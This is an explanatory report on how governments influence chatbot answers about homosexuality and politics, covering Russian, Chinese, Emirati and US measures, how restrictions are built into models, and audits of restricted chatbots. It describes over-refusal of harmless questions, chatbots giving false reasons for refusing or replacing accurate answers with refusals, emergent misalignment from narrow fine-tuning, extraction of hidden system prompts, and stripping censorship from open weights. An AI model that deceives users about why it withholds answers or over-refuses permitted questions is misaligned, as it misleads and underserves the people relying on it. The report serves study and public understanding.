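A model should answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to elicit forbidden content, but the cap on refusals does not protect every subject. The required question bank covers gender but not sexual orientation, so a model could refuse all questions about same-sex couples and still pass.

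Russia's government will face the same choice when it writes its values check. If it tests only for forbidden answers, developers will build models that change the subject. If it copies China's cap on refusals, developers will have to write approved answers about homosexuality, which could include Rapoport's ideology.

### A version of ChatGPT for the Emirates

A government can also influence what a model says by commissioning one. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that in February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials told him that it was for the government's own use. OpenAI planned to fine-tune an existing model because training a new one would cost too much. The chatbot would speak the local Arabic dialect and might have content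 restrictions. One person who worked on the project said that the UAE hoped it would express political views consistent with the monarchy's.

That last claim comes from one unnamed person and describes a hope, not a term of the contract, whose details were still under discussion at the time. Even so, the UAE was well placed to ask. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and national security adviser. MGX, a G42-backed investment company, had bought shares in OpenAI the previous October, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was looking for another $50 billion. A request from a government customer may influence a company more than a fine from the Tagansky court if the customer's relatives are also potential investors.

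People in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT, adapted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI planned to tell those users when a restriction applied. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asked about gay rights might see a message that the request violates local law. He mentions no such notice for the government's version, where the influence would be on the political line and so harder to flag in a message.

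There is a case for letting a government have such a product. A ministry can tell its press officers the official position, and giving it to software too is not obviously worse. The case weakens if the same version reaches schools or public services, where people ask questions for themselves and expect an honest answer. Because the contract is private, the main protection is the limits OpenAI has published on how far it will adapt ChatGPT to a country.

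### The US order on "woke AI"

The American government has openly used its purchasing power. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which applies to the language models that federal agencies buy and does not restrict what companies sell to anyone else. The preamble includes "transgenderism" among the concepts the administration objects to in AI systems, so the order touches on one of the two subjects of the propaganda laws.

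That December, the White House budget office implemented the order by telling agencies to write two principles into new contracts (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful on factual questions and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says it must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

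Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. They can also ask about system prompts, filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that had adjusted its model for the Russian or Emirati government might therefore have to tell the US government, even if it had never told its users.

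The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo does not ban any particular model and mainly requires information. But an agency can act on that information by ending the contract if it finds a breach and the vendor refuses to correct it. Hickok (2026) argues that the memo is too weak because vendors evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

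The instructions are in force, though agencies have applied them unevenly. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy issued directions to its contracting staff on 8 May in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide contracts, drafted a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, it did not list the clause among the changes planned for June. National security systems are exempt. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

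Supporters can fairly say that taxpayers of every party pay for these tools, and that a civil servant who asks for a summary of a report should not get the developer's politics with it. Few people would object to the two principles as written, but they are hard to apply to disputed subjects. The memo does not settle whether calling a transgender woman "she" is ordinary courtesy or an ideological judgement, or whether insisting on "he" is neutral. The administration has already put "transgenderism" on its list of objectionable concepts, so it is unlikely to treat the two pronouns alike.

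Still, the memo makes an exception for judgements that the user can readily see, while the Russian law and the Chinese standard do not. A vendor may therefore keep a slant in its model as long as it is open about the slant. The memo also recognises system instructions that a customer can add to a model, so a company can choose to adjust only the version it sells to agencies.

### Whom each method reaches, and who can check it

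| | Whom it reaches | What outsiders can see | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian status | Russian-controlled developers that want the benefits | The requirement, but no test yet | A refusal of status, against values that the AI law leaves undefined |
| Chinese standard | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China | The risks and pass marks, but not each company's questions | Perhaps a refusal to register a service, but not the cuts a company made in order to pass |
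| Emirati project | A developer that wants the deal | Only what insiders tell reporters | Very little, since there is no official order |
| US purchasing order | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | The order and the memo, but not most vendors' disclosures | The end of a contract, or the order itself |

A foreign company that can ignore a Russian fine can also ignore the values check, since it was never eligible for the status. Prior approval works on companies that want to be in the market and have something to lose there. Contracts reach further, because a government can offer one to a developer anywhere. None of the four methods reaches people who run an open model on their own computer or phone. Albergotti thinks such models will make AI harder for governments to control than social media was.

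People could read the propaganda laws and challenge them in court, a merit that these methods mostly lack. The activists in the *Bayev* case had a published law and a fine to challenge, and the Court of Justice could condemn Hungary's Act because it could examine the wording. An American vendor that loses a contract over "ideological neutrality" has a decision it can contest, and a Russian developer refused the status may have one too. But a user whose chatbot was trained to give the official view of marriage has received no decision, and probably doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

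## How a restriction is built into a model's answers

Where a company puts a restriction mostly determines whether users can notice it. The restriction can be in the training data, fine-tuning, system prompt, filters or web search. The company can also apply it only to users in one country or below a certain age.

### One question, five answers

The table lists five invented replies to a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot, "Is it normal to be gay?" It also shows where in the system a company could produce each reply.

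| Kind of reply | What the 15-year-old reads | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | "Yes. Some people in every country are gay, and it isn't an illness. You may be sure of your feelings or still working them out. If you want to talk to somebody, choose an adult you trust. You don't have to tell anyone before you're ready." | No restriction |
| Open refusal | "The law in your country doesn't let me discuss this with anyone under 18." | Filter, system prompt, usually with a country or age rule |
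| Refusal without a reason | "Let's talk about something else." | Filter, system prompt, fine-tuning |
| Silent omission | "People your age often have questions about their feelings. It can help to talk to a parent or a doctor." | System prompt, fine-tuning, search limits, training data |
| Reframing | "Most people are attracted to the opposite sex. Feelings like these are often a phase, and with your family's support they may pass." | Fine-tuning, system prompt |

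Both refusals withhold the same information, but the teenager learns from the open one that a law is the obstacle. A refusal without a reason may make the question seem shameful. Some refusals give a false reason. When asked about a banned bestseller, Yandex's assistant, Alice, usually replies that it doesn't know enough about the book, according to T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*.

The silent omission is hard to object to because every sentence in it is true. But the teenager asked a yes-or-no question and got no answer, only a hint that a doctor might help. The reframed reply is the worst of the five because it tells a gay teenager to wait for the feelings to go away while sounding as kind as the unrestricted reply.

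### Changing the model itself

The developer can restrict the training data by removing documents before training begins. In this case, these might include health advice, novels and news reports that treat gay people as ordinary. T-invariant calls this the most effective method of censorship because the model cannot output information it never learned, but adds that models tend to fill such gaps with plausible inventions. Homosexuality would also be harder to remove than a single event, since it comes up in biographies, medicine, law, songs and gossip. If the developer removed only the approving material, the model would learn about gay people from the insults that remained.

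Fine-tuning is much cheaper. After enough examples in which questions about sexuality are answered with "talk to your parents", the model will give the 15-year-old that advice without further instruction. The user sees an ordinary, fluent reply. The developer can keep a separate version for one country and go back to the earlier version if it saved a copy.

Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse questions, but the model often refuses ones the developer didn't mean to block. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces many false refusals of harmless requests to stock refusal sentences in the training examples. In one experiment, the researchers added a stock refusal only to examples whose question contained a chosen word. The model then refused more of the harmless questions containing that word and did about as well as before on the rest. Training on an explanation without the stock sentence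 caused fewer false refusals. A model carelessly trained to refuse questions about gay people might also refuse to explain Gay-Lussac's law of gases, because the name contains the word "gay".

### Adding restrictions around the model

An operator can restrict a model's answers through the system prompt, without further training. The operator adds a line such as "If the user may be under 18, do not discuss sexual orientation, and suggest talking to a parent", and the model mostly follows it from the next conversation on. Users see the model's answers but not the instruction. Models sometimes fail to follow such instructions, and persistent users can often get a model to disregard or reveal them.

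A filter scores each question or answer on how likely it is to concern a forbidden subject and blocks any that score above a set threshold. The user gets a fixed message instead of an answer. If the service displays text while the model is still writing, the user may see part of an answer appear and then vanish. According to T-invariant, most Russian AI models currently work this way because the official lists of banned people, organisations and books change quickly and a filter is far cheaper to update than a model.

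If the chatbot searches the web, the company can limit which sites the search returns. The 15-year-old might then get a summary of a health ministry's page on family values, with a proper link to it, and no sign that a sex education charity's page was left out. If the company uses a search engine that already omits pages the state has blocked, the chatbot won't find those pages either, and the company may not have to draw up a list of its own.

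The service applies the restriction to users based on their country or age. It can infer a user's country from their internet address, but a VPN often defeats this by making the connection appear to come from somewhere else.

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Where the restriction is | Time to change or undo it | Can it apply in one country only? | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
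| Training data | Months, and a new model | Only with a separate model | Gaps, which look like ordinary ignorance |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Yes, with a separate version | A slant, after many questions, but not its cause |
| System prompt | Minutes | Yes | Sometimes the wording, if the model repeats it |
| Filter | Minutes for a list of words, longer for a trained program | Yes | Identical refusals, error messages, vanishing answers |
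| Search limits | Minutes | Yes | Missing sites, by comparing links between countries |
| Country or age rule | Minutes | Yes | A different answer through a VPN or from an older user's account |

### What outsiders can find out

Someone who sees only a model's answers has to guess where a restriction is, though some restrictions leave technical traces. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models through an online service with questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max answered some sensitive prompts with HTTP 400, the code a server sends when it rejects a request, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. Restrictions in DeepSeek R1 also appear in smaller models that developers trained on its output, so at least some of them must be in R1 itself.

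The evidence is usually less clear. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared Chinese models' responses to requests that differed only in their political details, but could not separate the layers. Some models refused in one language and changed the subject in another, so the form of a restriction may depend on how someone uses the model.

If a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), anyone can run the model without the company's filters and see which restrictions remain. They can also remove some of those restrictions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that altered R1 without training it from scratch. One group removed the parameters most closely associated with censorship, and reported that the model then answered politically sensitive questions and did nearly as well as before on standard tests. With a closed model,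 outsiders can't tell whether a restriction comes from the model itself or from a filter.

Silent omissions are harder to detect than refusals because the tester has to know what is missing. The audit *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem with DeepSeek by comparing the reasoning the model displayed with its final answer. This method doesn't work if a company hides the reasoning.

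Users would not have to look for restrictions themselves if the company disclosed them. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that ChatGPT will indicate in each response what type of information it left out for legal reasons, and why. This is easy with a filter, because the program has a record of every block and can attach a notice to it. It is much harder with fine-tuning, because the model writes the altered answer directly and there is no deleted passage for a notice to describe. The company would have to train the model to add notices as well, and check that it did so reliably.

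### Why a filter can refuse but not reframe

A filter can only pass a text or replace it with something prepared in advance. This works for refusals, because "I can't discuss this" fits any question on the subject, but a reframed answer has to fit the particular question. A company could store an approved reply to "Is it normal to be gay?", but another teenager might ask whether a brother who has just come out needs a doctor, and the stored reply would not make sense. The company therefore needs the model itself to write the reframed answer, which it can achieve by changing what the model tends to write or by giving it instructions.

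A filter could send a flagged answer to a second model to rewrite, but the slant would come from that model's training or instructions. Limiting which pages a model can search can also slant its answers. If every page it receives describes homosexuality as a disorder, an accurate summary of those pages will too.

A system prompt is a quicker way to reframe answers than fine-tuning, but the results may not be consistent. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer as an economist with a particular outlook. The tone changed strongly, but the underlying ideology shifted less coherently. A government that wants the same judgement in every answer therefore has a reason to ask for fine-tuning, which is also harder to detect.

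### What else narrow fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning a model to give an official line on homosexuality may also change its answers on subjects the official line doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues found an extreme case of this. After they trained models to write code with security holes, the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The models seem to have learned the character of someone who would secretly write insecure code, as well as the code itself. In the 2026 paper's own tests, fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but this fell to zero when the researchers suppressed, throughout training, a pattern of internal activity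 that they associate with such a character.

The effect appears in many kinds and sizes of model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training changes behavior so widely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also spreads unevenly, so a few spot checks could miss it.

A restricted chatbot is more like the models that Graham and colleagues trained, because the training material was respectable. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with sober, defensible answers that leaned right or left. The model's answers then moved the same way on criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans. Fifty questions and answers about workplace policy shifted it leftwards almost as much as the left-leaning economics did. A model trained only on the opinions of a classical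 music snob replied, when asked about transgender people, that no surgery or "social affirmation" could change the sex recorded in their chromosomes. In Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support certain teams similarly changed some of its political positions, occasionally by a lot.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. The prompt had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning on economics, but usually a smaller one on other subjects. A system prompt therefore looks like the safer way to confine a change to one topic. Adding an equal amount of neutral training material only partly solved the problem with fine-tuning. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one lost most of it. The shifts were much smaller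 in Gemma-3, an open model from Google. The researchers did not test models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one answer for each side. The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had kept out of the training.

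The models also became worse at giving the other side's view when told to. Usually they could no longer recognise which answer matched the view requested. Training them further on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the new default in place. If a reframed chatbot lost this ability too, a teenager who asked it for the opinion of people who think being gay is normal might get the official view again.

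In other experiments, the effects of fine-tuning spread little. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), researchers fine-tuned seven kinds of model on feedback from particular groups, such as liberals or conservatives. Training on ratings of toxic language had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on toxicity. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning two models to better represent the five demographic profiles each matched worst. On average, this had no significant side effect across the other 58 profiles, but one model's five worst matches changed from all Americans to all elderly Chinese people.

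These results can be reconciled, because toxicity and emotional awareness have no obvious ideological connection, whereas people's opinions on economics and crime tend to go together, as do their opinions on homosexuality, marriage, religion and women's work. Training a model to disapprove of gay couples would probably also affect its answers on marriage, religion and women's work. The size of the effect is a guess, because none of these teams trained a model on the views a propaganda law is meant to promote.

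### How over-blocking adds up

Filters have a different side effect, which is that they also flag conversations that don't touch the banned topic. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations and 0.5% of them touch the topic. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 4,750 conversations correctly and 49,750 wrongly.

| | Conversations | Share blocked | Number blocked |
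|---|---|---|---|
| On the banned topic | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |
| On anything else | 995,000 | 5% | 49,750 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 54,500 |

About 91% of the blocks are errors, because the topic is so rare that even a small percentage of other conversations far outnumbers the conversations about it. A chatbot with the same rates as the filter would narrowly pass the refusal tests in China's standard. For even half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one in 210 other conversations.

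A good filter would probably wrongly flag less than 5% of ordinary traffic, much of which is recipes and homework. But even if it wrongly flagged only 1%, about two thirds of the blocks would still be errors. The errors would also be spread unevenly across topics. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models refused harmless tasks when told to answer as a person of a particular background. They refused 14.68% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.37% when asked whether one sentence followed from another. The study tested models, not filters, but a filter is likely to make errors on similar subjects, letting recipes through while blocking questions about HIV tests, school bullying or Oscar Wilde.

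A company can make the filter stricter by lowering its threshold. Suppose it then catches 99% of the conversations on the banned topic and wrongly flags 15% of the others. The change stops 200 more conversations on the banned topic and 99,500 more on other subjects.

A high fine can make it worthwhile to block even answers that are unlikely to be forbidden. Suppose a refusal costs the company *c* in lost goodwill, the fine is *F*, and a forbidden answer leads to a fine with probability *q*. The company then saves money, on average, by blocking any answer whose probability of being forbidden is greater than *c*/(*qF*).

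If a refusal costs a company one rouble and one forbidden answer in 200,000 leads to a fine, then a fine of 400,000 roubles makes the average cost of a forbidden answer two roubles. The company would lose less money by blocking any answer that is more than 50% likely to be forbidden. With a fine of 4 million roubles, as on each count against Roblox, the average cost rises to 20 roubles and the threshold for blocking drops to 5%.

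When a law is vague, the company has to assign each answer a higher probability of being illegal. If a law banned only sexually explicit material, a lawyer could be almost certain that the unrestricted reply to the 15-year-old was legal. If the law banned "distorted" ideas about social equivalence, the same lawyer might think an essay on Wilde's trial had a 10% chance of being illegal. If the company blocked every answer with more than a 5% chance of being illegal, it would block the essay even though its lawyer thought it was probably legal.

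### Estimating a user's age

With no finished answer to put an age label on, a chatbot company has to classify the user instead.

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, has estimated its users' ages since January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that a separate model estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the age the owner has stated. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics of conversation. When OpenAI is unsure, it treats the user as under 18. An adult who objects can send a live selfie or a photograph of an identity document to an outside firm, Persona, which deletes the image within seven days.

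Since August, users who say they are under 18, or whom the system judges to be under 18, have received a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by an American group that rates media for children, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, filters and interface features rather than a separate model. This version reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous challenges, sexual role play and extreme beauty standards. Homosexuality is not on OpenAI's list, and the testers found the advice on coming out generally suitable for teenagers. But once a company has built such a system, it can add another subject with little work.

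The restriction often fails to turn on because OpenAI's system mistakes minors for adults. At times this happened in about 12% of cases, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that rate would mean about 12 million minors treated as adults. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the method is imperfect but gives no error rate.

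Common Sense Media registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts from them over seven days, with mentions of puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teenage version, even after testers wrote that they were 13. The test can't establish an error rate, because it used only a handful of week-old accounts and the system may need a longer history. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a reply about how much people differ "at 13", so the model was clearly using the stated age even though the system that classifies accounts did not act on it.

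Under a law like Russia's Article 6.21.2, a reply of that kind could create a legal problem for the company. If the chatbot went on to describe a same-sex couple, the company would have a record of the user giving an age of 13 and could hardly claim not to have known. To be safe, it would have to classify more users as minors.

More adults would then lose answers that the law allows them. ChatGPT has already put some adults in the version for teenagers, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*. If roughly 900 million of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, each percentage point of error affects about nine million of them. If a chatbot had applied Hungary's old rule this way, a 30-year-old man mistaken for a teenager would have had to send a stranger a picture of his face before he could ask whether it was normal to be gay.

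## What tests of restricted chatbots have found

No published study appears to have tested how chatbots answer questions about homosexuality or gender transition under a propaganda law. Researchers have mostly tested Chinese models on Chinese politics and Russian ones on the war in Ukraine. They have measured how often these chatbots refuse, leave things out or give an official line. The reasons are much harder to establish, because a refusal may come from a law, from gaps in the training data, or from a company's wish to stay out of trouble.

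### A banned novel, "foreign agents" and Putin

Yandex's assistant, Alice, usually claims not to know enough about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling love story between two young men at a Soviet summer camp. T-invariant reports that Alice can begin to answer properly when asked indirectly, but a filter usually cuts the answer off. When users ask whether it has a filter, Alice explains why the question is improper.

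Missing training data therefore can't explain the refusal. A legal motive is likely, given the crackdown on such novels, but it's unclear whether Yandex was responding to the propaganda law, the extremism ruling, or simply its lawyers' advice. T-invariant doesn't say how many attempts it made, so this evidence is only anecdotal.

In August 2025 a pro-war blogger asked GigaChat, Sberbank's chatbot, for "objective, independent" Russian-language media. Its list included outlets that the state had labelled "foreign agents" or banned as "undesirable". The news outlet The Bell got similar recommendations and published them. A day later, according to Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’*, GigaChat was recommending state agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti instead, and no longer called its choices independent.

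Meduza's account mentions no new law or official order. The publicity was new, so Sberbank was probably trying to avoid embarrassment or a call from the Kremlin. But the labels come from Russian law, and without them Sberbank would have had little reason to be embarrassed.

Both GigaChat and Alice refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin. Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at the University of Passau who wrote about Russia's AI strategy in the October 2026 *Russian Analytical Digest*, discussed these refusals with Meduza in December. The chatbots won't say whether Putin is a good leader, for example. Russian law does not forbid answering yes, so the refusals go further than the law requires. Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, also consistently refused Russian-language questions about Putin, even when Google's search engine had the answers.

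Russian chatbots sometimes refuse to discuss topics that are taboo in another country. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* (2025) compared Russian chatbots with China's DeepSeek by asking them similar questions in Russian. DeepSeek described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square openly, although it refused in Chinese and English. GigaChat declined to discuss the events, then described them when the journalist asked about the "Tank Man" photograph, then declined to say how many people had died. No Russian propaganda law covers Tiananmen, so caution about an ally is a better explanation, and the uneven answers suggest a filter reacting to particular words. Meduza calls the exercise unscientific.

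### Why a refusal may not satisfy the state

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Russian chatbots were avoiding questions about the war, including the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk and the killing of civilians in Bucha, a Ukrainian town that Russian troops occupied in 2022. He said ChatGPT did answer and gave both sides.

Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, replied that avoiding the answer was "the best thing we can do for now" and that a bad answer would most likely have led to a ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. This is the best evidence of motive in any of the Russian cases because it comes from a senior manager at the company. It shows fear of the state, though not of any particular law, and his remarks were about the war.

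Another council member, Igor Ashmanov, objected to chatbots giving both sides as well as to their refusing to answer. He did not want a child to hear that one source blames Russian troops for the killings in Bucha while another says they were faked. "The child should have one answer," he said. That month Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions. So a company whose chatbot refuses every risky question may avoid a fine but still displease officials, who would prefer it to reframe the answers.

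By early 2026 Alice had moved closer to what Ashmanov wanted. In *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi describes asking Alice, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok seven questions about well-documented events in the war. According to Res Publica, he asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers. In Russian, Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its seven answers and dismissed the Bucha massacre as staged. In English, it refused 86% of the questions. *Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that in Ukrainian, Alice mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers.

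Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice writing a correct answer about Bucha in English and replacing it seconds later with a refusal. This suggests a filter, but the false answers in Russian must have another source, such as fine-tuning or training text full of Russian state media.

DeepSeek's results suggest that the training text may be part of the explanation. Its answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate, but two of its seven answers in Russian (29%) adopted the Kremlin's wording. DeepSeek is not a Russian company, so its Russian-language sources are a more likely cause than Russian law. Alice's higher score suggests that something specific to Yandex also matters.

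Even if the seven questions were a random sample of questions about the war, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 97%. Samokhodskyi calls Alice's answers an "information weapon" in his article, but in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, his description of the method, he writes that the aim is not to prove intent or infer causality. The results support this more modest description.

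### Counting refusals and omissions

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), the largest study to include Russian chatbots, looked for omissions as well as refusals. It analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, and the prompts were given in whichever of the six official United Nations languages a model supported. The models date from around 2024, and newer versions may behave differently.

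An evaluator model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia page. Overall, 3.3% of the answers were refusals, and 8.8% did not match the person. GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

The researchers also sorted refusals by form. They took varied wording as a sign that a refusal came from fine-tuning rather than a filter. GigaChat and YandexGPT often gave stock replies. Such replies are common enough in Russia that *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a general benchmark for models that work in Russian, has a scoring category for "No output because of the censor?"

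To find omissions, Noels and colleagues checked whether each answer linked the person to crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals. They counted a particular accusation or piece of praise as omitted if a model left it out but at least 80% of the models' answers included it. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out, so counting only refusals would have made it look open.

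This method depends on which models are compared. Most were Western, so they largely determined what counted as missing. Models that write short answers also omit more. For Chinese-born figures, the models agreed on an accusation or praise concerning crime in only 9 of 57 cases. The method would also be weak on homosexuality, because if most models described Tchaikovsky without mentioning that he was gay, it would record no omission.

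Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries, although Google had no American propaganda law to comply with. So when a chatbot refuses most often about its own country, its developer isn't necessarily responding to the government there.

### What Chinese models refuse and what they say instead

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, all from 2023 or 2025. They asked nearly all of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases in short replies, a method that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

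In Chinese, the refusal rates were 60% for BaiChuan, about 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. No American model exceeded 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That could be a deliberate evasion or an ordinary fabrication by a model trained on little text about him.

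Two checks support government restrictions as an explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so poor technology or general caution is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Models also refused more in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered much less than where the developer was. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

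*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* isolated the effect of a request's subject more precisely. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition. They grouped the requests in sets of three that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. They sent the requests in English to four Chinese and four American models and counted explicit refusals.

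| Where the activity takes place | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it pointed the user to official channels instead. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but 41.7% of requests to criticise one. That fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about people organising than about complaints.

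American models also refused far more often when the setting was China, which is hard to explain by law alone because their developers are not subject to the Chinese government in the same way. The gap was much larger for Chinese models, so government pressure is the most likely main cause, but some of the gap may come from safety training or from what models have read about the risks of protest in China.

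When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in explicit refusals between Chinese and foreign settings fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. Part of the difference was that more replies evaded the question instead of refusing outright. Evasive answers made up 23% of replies in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals would have understated how often questions went unanswered.

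Chatbots can also give the official line instead of refusing to answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to 32 politically sensitive prompts. Reviewers found Communist Party framing in 94% of Qwen's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. A third Chinese model, GLM, mostly gave accurate answers. The companies behind these three models work under the same national rules, so either the rules leave developers some choice or officials enforce them unevenly.

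### Separating a law from other causes

Each of the following comparisons removes some explanations for a restricted answer and leaves others.

| What the tester compares | What a difference would show | What it would not settle |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with and without the company's service around it | That the restriction is outside the model | Why the company added it |
| The same service before and after a new rule | That the answers changed at the right time | Whether another change in the same update was responsible |
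| The same question in several languages | That language matters | Whether through the training text or a rule the company applies to one language |
| The same question with one detail changed | That this detail triggers the restriction | Whether the company fears a law, its customers or bad publicity |

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how 19 models handled requests involving benign political claims and claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests but 18% of those critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower on the China-critical requests. Moonshot's own service for Kimi K3 rejected 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts with an error message, so the model did not produce those refusals.

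The same model can therefore seem more or less restricted depending on how a tester reaches it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tested models on company reports, recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese providers. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which all refused the same five questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused no questions through an intermediary's service, but the researchers warn that it might have done so through the service run by its developer, Moonshot.

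Anyone could make the same comparison in Russia by putting the same questions to the open and online versions of Sberbank's GigaChat, provided the model versions match. Sberbank's developers have released three GigaChat models openly, and *GigaChat Family* (2025) states that the version they offer online includes a "censorship filter".

**Before and after China's 2023 rules.** ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, and was the only one that predated China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with the rules increasing refusals, but one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate. Versions of a model can also differ greatly without a new rule. In the Taiwan test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, an earlier DeepSeek model passed 5 of 10 questions in Chinese and the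 later R1 passed none, though both came out after the 2023 rules.

State censorship shapes the text available for training, so it can affect a model even if no one instructs the developer. Noels and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but not when asked in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it evaluated. Fortune (2026), reporting on a *Nature* paper about Chinese state media in training data, notes that the evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American developers' models.

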